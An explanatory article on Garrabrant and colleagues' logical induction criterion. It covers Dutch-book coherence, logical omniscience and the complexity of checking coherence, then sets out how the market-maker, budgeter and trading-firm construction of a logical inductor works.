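# Logical induction and coherence approached in the limit

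## Why exact coherence is too much to ask of a bounded reasoner

Logical induction is a standard for judging the probabilities that a reasoner with limited computing time gives to logical and mathematical claims. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed it in *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as market prices and require, roughly, that no betting strategy a computer could run efficiently can make unlimited money from those prices at limited risk. Prices that meet the standard obey the laws of probability in the limit, though they may break them at any point along the way. This makes the standard a candidate for judging how much inconsistency to tolerate in systems that learn, such as language models.

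Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish empirical uncertainty from logical uncertainty. Probability theory mostly deals with the empirical kind, which can't be resolved by thought alone. For example, if a computer is about to print "odd" or "even" depending on a coin toss that nobody in the room saw, someone has to look at the coin to find out how it fell. If the output depends instead on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, the uncertainty is logical, because anyone who thinks for long enough can work out the answer. A bounded reasoner, which has limited computing time and cannot see at once all that its beliefs imply, has plenty of both kinds.

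### Coherence and the argument from betting

Suppose a reasoner gives a probability to each sentence in a finite list. A consistent world for that list is a logically possible way to mark every sentence true or false. If the list is "it will rain tomorrow", "the train will be late" and "it will rain tomorrow and the train will be late", there are eight ways to mark the three sentences. Logic allows only four of them, because the third sentence must be true exactly when the first two are both true. The probabilities are coherent if we can give the consistent worlds nonnegative weights that add up to 1, such that each sentence's probability equals the total weight of the worlds in which it is true.

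Suppose someone assigns probability 0.7 to rain, 0.6 to a late train and 0.2 to both. Each number looks reasonable alone, but the weights of the rainy worlds and the late-train worlds add up to 1.3. Since the total weight of all worlds is 1, the worlds with both rain and a late train must have a weight of at least 0.3. No weighting of the worlds can match all three probabilities, so they are incoherent.

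*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) defines coherence, relative to a set of axioms, for probabilities assigned to the infinitely many sentences of a formal language such as that of arithmetic. Every theorem must have probability 1, and when the axioms rule out two sentences being true together, the probability that one or the other holds must be the sum of their separate probabilities. It follows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1, and that if A implies B then P(A) ≤ P(B).

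The best-known argument that beliefs should be coherent comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who wrote in the 1920s and 1930s. It treats a person's probability for a sentence as the price at which they will buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets at those prices that loses the person money however the facts turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who assigns 0.51 to a sentence and 0.51 to its negation. They will pay $1.02 for two tickets, exactly one of which will win, so they lose two cents.

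The traveller above is also open to a larger guaranteed loss. At the stated prices, they buy the rain ticket for 70 cents and the late-train ticket for 60, and sell the ticket on both for 20, for a net cost of $1.10. If only one of these events happens, they collect one dollar. If both happen, they collect two dollars and pay out one. If neither happens, they collect nothing. They therefore lose at least ten cents in every case.

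More generally, any betting prices that break the probability axioms allow a Dutch book, and, as John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved in 1955, prices that obey the axioms do not, given suitable restrictions on the bets. The theorem's implications for rationality are less clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey mentioned the book only in passing, while de Finetti identified degrees of belief with betting prices and gave the word "coherent" this use. The threat of losing money is not a sufficient argument for coherence, because a person can decline to bet, and a foolish bookmaker could take the other side of every bet and hand the incoherent person a sure gain, which Alan Hájek has called a "Czech Book". Ramsey and de Finetti both took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency, and that reading seems more defensible. The person with two 51-cent tickets has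 valued a certain dollar at $1.02, and the sure loss reveals that inconsistency.

### Logical omniscience

What coherence requires depends on how much logic goes into the phrase "consistent world" in its definition. Suppose it includes arithmetic, and let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so if φ is true, every statement implies it, including 1+1=2. But if A implies B, a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of B as of A. So, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applies to the negation of φ, and φ must have probability 0. Either way, coherence rules out about 10%, the sensible answer for someone who has not done the calculation.

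Exact coherence requires a reasoner to know every logical consequence of what it already knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains that a coherent assignment of probabilities that accepts the usual axioms of arithmetic can still be unsure about statements those axioms do not settle. But it must be certain of every digit of pi, because the axioms settle those.

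Suppose a reasoner offers ten tickets on the digit, one for each value from 0 to 9, at ten cents each, and the winning ticket pays a dollar. The prices add up to a dollar, so a customer who knows no more than the reasoner will find no sure profit. A customer who has run the calculation can buy just the winning ticket. By de Finetti's definition that is a Dutch book, since the ticket pays in every consistent world. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, note that the customer needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner does not. The loss shows that the customer was better informed, and it is hardly evidence of a fault in the reasoner's thinking.

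Coherence can be the wrong goal for a bounded reasoner, even when treated as an ideal that real reasoners often fall short of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a person who must post odds on a sentence that is in fact a logical truth, when they have no idea whether it is one. Only a probability of 1 protects them from a sure loss, but 0.5 seems more reasonable given how little they know, since choosing 1 would be a lucky guess.

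Coherence also doesn't help a reasoner decide how to change its beliefs as it keeps working. In his slides on *Logical Induction*, Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the 2016 proposal, used the claim that the tenth digit of the square root of 10 is a 7 as an example. He suggested a probability of 10% after a minute's thought, 1% after a day and 0% given unlimited time. Only the 0% is coherent. Some incoherent probabilities are plainly better than others (50% after a minute would be a strange place to start), but exact coherence provides no way to rank them.

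### How hard it is to check

Exact coherence is still out of reach in general if we set arithmetic aside and ask only for consistency with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Coherence then becomes computable, but deciding whether given probabilities for a finite list of such sentences are coherent is an NP-complete problem, called probabilistic satisfiability. This means it belongs to a large family of problems whose solutions can be verified quickly, but which no known method can solve quickly in every case.

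Checking whether a list of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete. It is at least as hard as satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, because if every sentence on the list has probability 1, the list is coherent exactly when all the sentences can be true together. If a list of k probabilities is coherent, a result in linear algebra guarantees that some weighting of at most k+1 worlds reproduces it, and anyone given those worlds and their weights can confirm this quickly. Finding them is hard, because n independent yes-or-no facts give 2ⁿ worlds to search, and 300 facts give more worlds than there are atoms in the observable universe.

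A bookmaker is also limited, because a set of posted prices may contain a Dutch book that nobody can recognise in a reasonable time. A reader's comment on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Take n clauses, each of the form "this and that and not the other", and offer a ticket on each that costs one dollar and pays n+1 dollars if the clause is true. Buying the whole set costs n dollars, so a single winning ticket more than covers the outlay. The buyer is therefore sure to gain exactly when every possible world makes at least one clause true, and establishing that is as hard as proving that a satisfiability problem has no solution.

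No brain, computer or data centre can reliably keep a large set of connected probabilities coherent by checking it. Faster hardware helps little, because if a method has to look through all 2ⁿ worlds, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more facts in the same time. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no cleverer method will remove the difficulty in every case.

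NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, and many lists that come up in practice are easy. It also takes little computation to be coherent by picking one world at random and answering every question as if it were the actual one, with probabilities of 0 and 1. A reasoner who did this could never lose to a bookmaker relying on "and", "or" and "not" alone, but its answers would be useless as a guide to anything. If the chosen world must also agree with a body of known facts, finding one is the satisfiability problem again.

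Putting arithmetic back makes the task impossible. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues state that no computable distribution is coherent over a theory strong enough to describe computations. Suppose a program P gave every arithmetical sentence a coherent probability. Let D be a program that runs P on the sentence "D prints 0" (a standard trick lets a program refer to its own code). D prints 1 if the probability is above one half and 0 otherwise. P is incoherent in both cases. If D prints 1, the axioms refute "D prints 0", so a coherent P would have given that sentence probability 0. If D prints 0, the axioms prove the sentence, so a coherent P would have given it probability 1.

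### Three demands in place of one

No computable reasoner can have exact coherence over arithmetic, so the requirement must be relaxed. It helps to distinguish coherence at every moment from approximate coherence at finite times and from coherence in the limit.

Doubts about requiring coherence at every moment are old. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) took it as an axiom that logically equivalent propositions have equal probabilities, but warned that this was not entirely obvious as a claim about reasonable beliefs. He discussed a possible modification in a section on degrees of belief about mathematical theorems. In 1967, Ian Hacking went further and proposed weakening the Dutch book requirement. Under such proposals, a reasoner need not respect an implication until someone has proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues consider Hacking's approach similar in spirit to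 theirs, but they object that such proposals leave open how to assign probabilities before the proof is found, which is when a reasoner most needs them.

Approximate coherence at finite times is meant to fill that gap. Consider the claims that a certain program returns 0 on input 7 and that it returns 1 on input 7. A reasoner that is unable to run the program may still know that these claims cannot both be true. Its probabilities for them should then add up to at most 1, or only slightly more, well before it learns the output. This requires far less than omniscience, because it is often much easier to see that two claims exclude each other than to find out which of them, if either, is true. Asking for approximate coherence does not by itself specify how close the probabilities must come to coherence, for which claims, or how soon.

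Coherence in the limit requires only that a reasoner's probabilities converge to a coherent assignment. The idea goes back to Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964), a study of probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. Gaifman showed that any coherent assignment amounts to a weighted mixture of all the complete and consistent ways of settling which sentences are true. Such a mixture describes what someone might believe after thinking forever. In 2012 Abram Demski proposed looking for algorithms that approach it by producing a convergent sequence of probabilities for each sentence, with limits that are jointly coherent. The distribution his algorithm approaches comes, roughly, from drawing programs at random, with a preference for short ones, reading their output as claims, and keeping the claims consistent with those already accepted.

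A computer can achieve coherence in the limit, unlike coherence at every moment, but on its own this is a very weak requirement. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues observe that an algorithm could give arbitrary probabilities to a claim about a computation until it had run the computation, then switch to 0 or 1, and still be coherent in the limit. Until the program finished, the algorithm could give probability 1 to both the claim that it returns 0 and the claim that it returns 1. Demski also required that at stage n the algorithm give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less, but this does not solve the problem, because it places no constraint on a theorem whose proof is longer.

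Learned models raise the same problem less neatly. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. If someone asks it how likely a claim is, it will usually produce a number, called an elicited probability, which is the probability the model gives for that claim in that wording and context. Nothing in the model's construction makes these numbers coherent, and it doesn't read them off a table of weighted worlds. Training on text by people who are mostly consistent may make the answers more consistent, but how much has to be measured. Suppose a user asks for the probability that a bill will pass by June and, in a separate conversation, the probability that it will pass by December. The answers come from separate runs, so unless someone adds a step that compares them, the probability for June can be higher.

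## The logical induction criterion: prices, proofs and traders

Requiring coherence only in the limit places no constraint on the probabilities at any finite stage. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore put a condition on the whole sequence of probabilities, which they treat as prices in a market. A market meets their logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and a market that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor. Each of these terms has an exact definition.

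### Prices and proofs

A pricing is a computable rule that gives every sentence of a formal language a rational number from 0 to 1. The number is both a probability and the price at which the reasoner must buy or sell one-dollar tickets, now called shares, on the sentence. A market is a computable sequence of pricings, one for each day, or step in the reasoner's work. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the market as a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, which the reasoner fills in one column at a time.

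The reasoner has to write its probabilities down because what someone already believes can differ from what they could work out. Most people know at once that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count if the row of ones is long. The spreadsheet records only what the reasoner has worked out by a given day.

The proofs come from a separate source, the deductive process, which is a computable procedure that outputs a finite list of sentences each day. Each list contains everything on the earlier lists. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A database of machine-checked proofs that mathematicians keep adding to would also work.

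The definition uses plausible worlds to value shares in sentences that nobody has proven or refuted. A world is any assignment of true or false to all the sentences. It is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence on that day's list true. A plausible world may contradict arithmetic, because those rules do not settle even a simple equation like "1+1=2". A world in which that equation is false can stay plausible until the deductive process lists the equation. Similarly, the 87,653rd digit of pi may be both a 3 and a 7 in a plausible world until something on the list rules this out.

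This test is loose, but a limited reasoner can carry it out. A computer can check in finite time whether marking finitely many sentences true or false is consistent with a finite list, but no program can check in general whether it is consistent with everything that follows from the axioms. As the list grows, it rules out more worlds. If the process eventually lists every theorem, the worlds never ruled out are exactly those consistent with the axioms.

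### What a trader does

A trader bets against the market. Suppose that on some day φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and a trader buys three shares of φ and sells two shares of ψ. It pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, so its holdings from the order are

3φ − 2ψ − 0.60 = 3·(φ − 0.40) − 2·(ψ − 0.30).

Each bracket on the right stands for one share bought at the current price, and a negative number in front of a bracket means a sale. Replacing each true sentence with 1 and each false one with 0 gives the value of the holdings in a given world. The trader gains $2.40 if φ is true and ψ is false, and loses $2.60 if ψ is true and φ is false.

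A trading strategy for day n always has this form:

Tₙ = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + ξ₂·(φ₂ − Pₙ(φ₂)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)).

Here Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n, and each coefficient ξ is a number of shares. If we value the trade at that day's prices, by replacing φ with Pₙ(φ), every bracket becomes zero and so does the sum. This is true for any coefficients and prices. The trader has exchanged cash for shares of equal market value, so it can gain only if the shares' eventual value differs from their price.

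Each coefficient is a formula that can use rational numbers and the prices up to and including day n, combined by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and division by numbers no less than 1. In one example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader compares the prices of φ and "not not φ" on day 5, then buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one. The number of shares it trades of each equals the price gap in dollars. If φ is priced at 40 cents and "not not φ" at 46 cents, the trader buys 0.06 shares of φ and sells 0.06 shares of "not not φ". The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the trader gains 0.06 times 6 cents, or 0.36 cents.

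The trader does not have to predict whether φ is true, or even process what φ is about. Many forecasting methods require each expert on a panel to predict the outcome, then pool the predictions. A trader can instead trade on only one kind of inconsistency.

A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if a single program, given n, writes out the strategy for day n within a polynomial number of steps in n, such as n² or 5n³ + 10. With a limit of n² steps, the program has 10,000 steps on day 100 and a million on day 1,000. If the strategy depends on what the deductive process has listed so far, the program must compute that list within the same limit.

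The time limit applies only to writing down a bet, and settling the bet may take far longer. The sentence "the 10ⁿth digit of pi is a 7" is short even when n is large, so a trader can buy shares in it long before anyone could compute the digit.

### When a trader exploits the market

Suppose we add up all of a trader's trades up to day n and work out what they are worth in each world that is plausible on day n. Repeating this for every day gives the set

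{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n },

where W(…) is the value of the holdings in world W. Garrabrant and colleagues call these values the plausible assessments of the trader's net worth. The trader exploits the market if the set is bounded below but not above. In other words, there is some amount of money that the trader never risks losing more than, and no limit on how much it may be ahead.

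Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share each day. Suppose also that the deductive process lists the sentence on day 100, and that until then it is false in some plausible world. On day 99 the trader has spent $49.50 on shares that may be worthless, which is the most it ever stands to lose. On day 100 it owns 100 shares that cost $50 and are worth $100 in every plausible world, so it is $50 up. Its net worth then rises by 50 cents a day without limit, reaching $500 on day 1,000, so the trader exploits the market. It would still do so if the proof took a million days, because the risk would be almost $500,000 but still bounded.

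Traders can exploit a market by betting on sentences that the deductive process never settles, because their shares are valued in each plausible world and don't have to be paid out on proof. Take two sentences φ and ψ such that Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but can neither prove nor refute either one. (An undecidable sentence and its negation are the simplest such pair.) A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents each, which costs $5. As long as both sentences are false in some plausible world, the trader's net worth in that world is −$5. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader's net worth is at least $5. The trader never collects the money, because neither sentence is ever proven. But if the prices stay the same and the trader repeats the order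 every day, its net worth grows by at least $5 a day after "φ or ψ" is listed, so it exploits the market.

If the trader bought only φ at 20 cents a day, it would not exploit the market. Since φ has no proof, there is always a plausible world in which it is false, and in that world the trader's losses grow without limit.

A trader cannot exploit a market through a single day's mispricing either. Suppose that a logical inductor's prices all drop to zero on day 23 and return to normal on day 24. A trader programmed to buy a million shares of "1+1=2" on day 23 would pay nothing and end up a million dollars ahead. It would gain nothing more after that, so its net worth is bounded above. Every order is for a finite number of shares, so any trader's profit from one bad day is finite. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market which differs from a logical inductor on only finitely many days is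 also a logical inductor, whatever its prices on those days.

### Why trades must vary continuously with prices

Sentences can refer to the market's own prices, because a market is a computation and arithmetic can describe computations. For each day, there is a sentence χ that is true if and only if its own price that day is below 50 cents.

Suppose a trader could buy one share of χ whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. If the price is 49 cents, χ is true and the trader gains 51 cents. If the price is 50 cents, χ is false and the trader keeps the 50 cents it received for a worthless share. The trader gains at least 50 cents at any price. There is a new sentence of this kind every day, and the trader can wait for each bet to settle before making the next, so it never risks more than a dollar. It would exploit every market, so no market could meet a criterion that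 allowed such traders.

The problem is the sudden switch between buying and selling at 50 cents. The definition rules out such switches because a formula built from the permitted operations is always continuous, so a small enough change in prices makes only a small change in the order. If p is the price of χ, a trader may buy 100·(0.5 − p) shares, where a negative amount means a sale, capped at one share bought or sold. It then buys one share at 49 cents or less, sells one share at 51 cents or more, and trades smaller amounts in between, reaching zero at 50 cents. If the market sets the price at exactly 50 cents, this trader makes no trade and so gains nothing.

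If a trader's orders vary continuously with price, and it buys at one price and sells at another, then at some price in between it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues use a version of this fact for many sentences at once to prove that a computable logical inductor exists.

"Logical Induction" interprets continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can read prices. This limit is a concession to the market, because χ is false when it costs exactly 50 cents, and anyone who could see the exact price and act on it would have a sure profit. A market that prices sentences about itself needs some such concession, but it could take other forms. One alternative mentioned in the paper is to hide the prices from traders and show them only randomly drawn answers, in which a sentence priced at 70 cents comes out true 70% of the time.

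### How the criterion differs from a ban on Dutch books

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weakening of the classical condition that a reasoner's prices should allow no Dutch book. A reasoner fails the classical condition if a Dutch book exists, even if nobody could ever find it. It fails the new criterion only if a program that runs in polynomial time can win without limit by betting at its prices.

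Limiting traders to polynomial time does not by itself protect a reasoner from a trader with one extra fact built in. Someone who has computed the 87,653rd digit of pi can write the answer into a trader's program, and the trader can then buy the winning ticket at ten cents every day until the market corrects its price. If the market does so once the proof arrives, the trader's profit is finite and doesn't count as exploiting the market. The same is true of any finite number of facts. To exploit a market, a trader must generate an endless supply of good bets in polynomial time. A reasoner can therefore be ignorant of any particular fact for a while and still meet the criterion.

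In other ways the criterion is more demanding than the classical condition, because a trader can buy on one day and sell on another, while a Dutch book is a set of bets at one moment's prices. Suppose the price of an undecidable sentence swings forever between 40 and 60 cents, and the price of its negation swings the opposite way, so that the two always add up to a dollar. No single day's prices allow a Dutch book. But a trader can exploit the market by repeatedly buying one share at 40 cents and selling it at 60, making 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40 cents.

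Another trader might make the same trades in batches of 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 and so on. It profits on every batch, but it has to put up $4, then $40, then $400. After counting its earlier winnings, its worst assessments are −$4, −$38 and −$378, and they keep falling, so it does not exploit the market. Without a limit on risk, even sensible prices would fail the test. A gambler who bets on fair coin tosses and doubles the stake after every loss comes out ahead with each win, so they can make as much as they like if nobody limits their debt.

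A Dutch book also guarantees a profit in every consistent world, whereas a trader can exploit a market without being sure of any profit. Suppose the price of an undecidable sentence drifts down towards zero. Roughly speaking, a trader can spend 50 cents on a share when the price reaches 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it reaches 25, and so on, halving its spending each time. If the sentence is false, the trader loses only what it spent, which is less than a dollar in total. If the sentence is true, its shares are worth a dollar each and their number grows without limit. Because the sentence is undecidable, both possibilities stay plausible forever and nobody will find out whether the trader made a profit. The trader still exploits the market by the definition, so a logical inductor can't let the price of such a sentence go to zero.

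These differences make "weakening" a slightly misleading description. The criterion allows any finite loss and any Dutch book that is too hard to find, but it rules out markets that fail to learn or whose prices never converge, both of which the classical condition allows.

### Is polynomial time the right limit?

The sentence χ shows why traders' computing time needs some limit. Since a market is computable, a trader with unlimited computing time could calculate the day's price of χ in advance and then place a fixed order to buy or sell one share, whichever is profitable. The continuity rule would not stop this, because a fixed order does not react to prices. The trader would make at least 50 cents on each bet, so no computable market could meet the criterion.

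The same argument shows that no market whose prices can be computed in polynomial time is a logical inductor, as long as its deductive process covers enough arithmetic to describe computations, because a polynomial-time trader could compute the prices too. A logical inductor must therefore do more computation than any of the traders it has to keep from exploiting it. If the traders are limited more strictly, the market can need less computation.

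Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time mainly for convenience. Running two polynomial-time programs one after the other still takes polynomial time, so it is easy to build complicated traders out of simple ones. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the choice is not crucial to the definition. If traders had to finish within a number of steps proportional to n², for example, the inductor would be "dumber" but have a better running time. The market would no longer have to learn patterns that only slower programs can detect. Traders limited to linear time would also work, although the market would lose some of the full criterion's properties.

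Polynomial time is a crude measure of what a real bettor can do. A program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, although it already needs about 10³⁰ steps on day 2. The criterion also ignores the work that went into writing a trader's program, so the program can include a fact that took centuries to compute. These choices are reasonable in a theory of the long run, where any fixed amount of work eventually becomes negligible. They are less reasonable for judging a system after a limited time, when it matters a great deal whether a bettor needs a second or a century to find a profitable bet.

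The other parts of the definition are adjustable too. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the framework needs only a way to list the traders and a way to list the sentences that turn out to be true. Instead of theorems, those sentences could, for example, describe the pixels in a webcam image, and the market would then learn to predict what the camera shows. A single market could also handle both pixels and theorems.

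## An algorithm whose prices meet the criterion

To prove that their criterion can be met, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that generates a market meeting it for any deductive process. Each day the program combines a growing list of polynomial-time traders into one large trader, then posts prices at which this trader can gain almost nothing. The program's three parts are called the market maker, the budgeter and the trading firm.

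### Prices that leave a trader nothing to gain

The market maker trades with a single trader. Each day it receives the trader's strategy as a formula, so it can calculate what the trader would buy or sell at any prices before it posts them.

Suppose the strategy trades only one sentence. The proof uses a rule that adds the number of shares ordered to the price, then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. If the trader buys 0.2 shares at 40 cents, for example, the rule moves the price to 60 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding shares to dollars is odd, but the rule raises the price when the trader buys and lowers it when the trader sells. If the rule leaves a price unchanged, the trader either orders nothing at that price, buys at one dollar, or sells at zero. The trader cannot profit in any of these cases, because a share always pays between zero and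 one dollar.

Such a price always exists. The trader's orders vary continuously with the price, so the adjusted price does too, and it always lies between 0 and 1. If we plot the adjusted price against the original one, the curve runs from the left edge of a unit square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two prices are equal.

When a strategy trades several sentences, the order for one can depend on the price of another, so the market maker has to find all the prices together. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers this case. Any continuous rule that maps a cube of any number of dimensions into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Here the cube has one dimension for each sentence. At the fixed point the trader cannot gain on any sentence, whether it is true or false, so it cannot gain overall.

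Brouwer's theorem does not provide a way to find the fixed point, and applying the rule repeatedly may not reach it. Take the trader from the previous section that orders 100·(0.5 − p) shares at price p, capped at one share bought or sold. Starting from 49 cents, the rule moves the price to a dollar, then to zero, and alternates between the two forever, never reaching the fixed point at 50 cents, where the trader would order nothing.

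The market maker therefore uses brute force. On day n, it goes through all possible lists of fractions as prices and stops at the first list where the trader's order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. The test allows this small profit because the exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers. Fractions close enough to the fixed point give almost the same profit, so some list always passes. Each test takes finite time, because if the strategy trades m sentences, there are only 2ᵐ combinations of true and false to check. Sentences that the strategy doesn't trade get a price of 0.

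The trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, so its total gain is always less than a dollar. This is true in every world, including worlds where a sentence and its negation are both true. The market maker can therefore set these prices without using any logic or proofs.

### A limit on each trader's losses

The criterion covers infinitely many traders, but the market maker can handle only one. Adding all their orders together and treating the sum as a single trader doesn't solve this, because one trader's losses can offset another's gains. Suppose one trader loses a dollar a day and has a weight of 1/2 in the sum, while another gains a dollar a day and has a weight of 1/4. The combined trader loses 25 cents a day, so the market maker can easily keep its profits down without stopping the second trader from exploiting the market.

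The budgeter solves this by limiting how much each trader can lose. Given a trader and a limit of b dollars, it leaves the trader's orders alone as long as the trader's net worth stays above −b in every plausible world. When an order could take the trader past the limit, the budgeter shrinks it until the worst plausible outcome is exactly −b. If the trader's original orders would have reached the limit, the budgeter blocks all later orders.

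For example, suppose the limit is $5, the trader is already $3 down in some plausible world, and today's order could lose another $4 there. Only $2 of the budget is left, so the budgeter halves the order. Since the possible loss depends on prices that the market maker hasn't posted yet, the budgeter has to write the adjustment as a formula. It multiplies the order by

1 / max(1, today's loss ÷ money left),

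using whichever plausible world makes this number smallest. The formula uses only operations that traders are allowed to use, so the shrunken order still varies continuously with prices.

If a trader exploits a market, its net loss never exceeds some fixed amount. A budget above that amount never affects its orders, so the budgeted version exploits the market too.

The budgeter is also the part of the algorithm that uses the deductive process. When the process lists a theorem, worlds in which the theorem is false stop being plausible, and the budgeter no longer counts a trader's losses in them. A trader that has bet on the theorem may then have more money to trade with, unless it has already reached its limit. This does not free up money for a trader that has bet against the theorem. Proofs have no other direct effect on prices, although a trader's program can generate proofs and bet on them.

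### Every trader in one firm

The trading firm needs a list of all polynomial-time traders, but no program can tell in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a standard trick, which is to list every pair of a program and a polynomial. To get a pair's strategy for day n, the firm runs the program for the number of steps that the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, the pair makes no trades that day. Every pair therefore defines a polynomial-time trader, and every polynomial-time trader appears on the list.

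The trader in position k joins the firm on day k. The firm includes a copy of it for every whole-dollar budget b and multiplies that copy's orders by 2 to the power −(k+b). The first trader's copies have weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. The weights of the second trader's copies add up to 1/4.

There are infinitely many budgets, but the firm can still calculate its order in finite time. It works out the most a trader could have lost so far. Copies with budgets above that amount all place the same order, so the firm can treat them as one copy with their combined weight.

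To see how this produces a price, suppose that only the first two traders on the list trade φ today, and that neither has come near losing a dollar. At price p, the first orders 0.6 − p shares, so it buys below 60 cents and sells above. The second orders 0.9 − p shares. The firm's total order is

½·(0.6 − p) + ¼·(0.9 − p) = 0.525 − 0.75p,

which is zero when p = 0.7. At 70 cents the first trader sells 0.1 shares and the second buys 0.2. After weighting, each order comes to 0.05 shares, so they cancel out. In effect the two traders have bet against each other, and the firm as a whole has no stake in φ. The price is an average of 60 cents and 90 cents in which the first trader counts twice as much as the second.

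The market maker only has to get close to this price. On day 2 it may let the firm gain up to 25 cents, so it could accept any price from about 26 cents to a dollar. By day 10 the limit is less than a tenth of a cent, so the price must be between roughly 69.6 and 70.2 cents.

### Why no trader exploits the market

The complete algorithm repeats two steps each day. The trading firm uses all past prices to produce a strategy, which is a formula that gives its orders for any prices that could be set that day. The market maker then uses this formula to find the day's prices.

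The proof that the resulting market is a logical inductor is by contradiction, and starts by assuming that some polynomial-time trader exploits the market. This trader has some position k on the list. It joins the firm on day k and so misses its first few trades, but this changes its net worth by at most a fixed amount, so it still exploits the market. Some budget b is also large enough never to affect its orders. The firm receives the gains of the copy with budget b multiplied by 2 to the power −(k+b), which is a constant, though possibly tiny, fraction.

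The other copies could all lose money. A copy with a budget of b dollars can lose at most b, and if we multiply each budget by its weight and add up the results, the total is $2. So the firm's net worth in any plausible world is at least

2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ × (the trader's net worth) − 2.

If the trader's net worth has no upper limit, neither does the firm's. But the market maker keeps the firm's total gain below a dollar in every world, so no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

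The firm does not run in polynomial time, because the polynomials on its list keep getting larger. The proof still holds, since the market maker works on any strategy that can be written as a formula. The firm's longer running time also lets the market do more computation than any of the traders it has to withstand.

### How the prices learn

The weights change as traders lose money. Suppose the two traders in the example place the same kind of order on a new sentence every day, and that each sentence is true and the deductive process lists it the next day. At 70 cents, the first trader sells a tenth of a share each day and loses 3 cents on it. After 34 days it has lost more than a dollar, so its copy with a $1 budget stops trading. That copy had half of the trader's weight, so the trader's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The two traders now have equal weight, and the price rises to 75 cents.

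Losing a second dollar halves the first trader's weight again and moves the price to 80 cents, and losing a third moves it to 84. If these were the only traders, the price would approach 90 cents. But the list also includes a trader that orders 1 − p shares, so the price rises above 90 cents. The second trader then starts selling true sentences at a loss, and its weight falls too.

The market's prices are therefore a weighted compromise among all efficiently computable methods of prediction, and methods that lose money come to count for less. A successful trader's weight does not increase, but the trader gains influence as its rivals' weights fall, and also by placing larger orders if its program raises its stakes as it wins. A trader never regains lost weight, even if its predictions were right. For example, if a trader spends $3 on shares of an unproven sentence, it is $3 down in any plausible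 world where the sentence is false, so its copies with budgets of up to $3 stop trading. They don't start again even if the sentence turns out to be true.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of inductive inference. Solomonoff's predictor, which no computer can run, considers every computable hypothesis about its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and uses Bayes' theorem to find the best. The trading firm also combines a huge range of methods, but it needs only the first n of them on day n, and no member has to predict everything.

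The algorithm can learn logical relationships this way without having them built into its pricing rule. If we number the basic sentences of arithmetic, the deductive process gives it only a series of statements such as "#92305 or #19666 is true" and "#8517 is false". Given a deductive process for set theory, it would learn about set theory instead. In slides on the result, Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that a reasoner doesn't need hard-coded coherence to avoid exploitation, because a powerful enough procedure for balancing bets "can and must learn" to mimic the deductive rules that settle them. The algorithm does have some logic built in, since it needs rules for "and", "or" and "not" to decide which worlds are plausible. But it uses that logic to work out what the traders' bets are worth, and the prices respond only through the traders.

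### What it would cost to run

Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time for the algorithm. They describe it as "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the firm lists traders and the market maker tries fractions. They chose their definitions to make the theory clear, and call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

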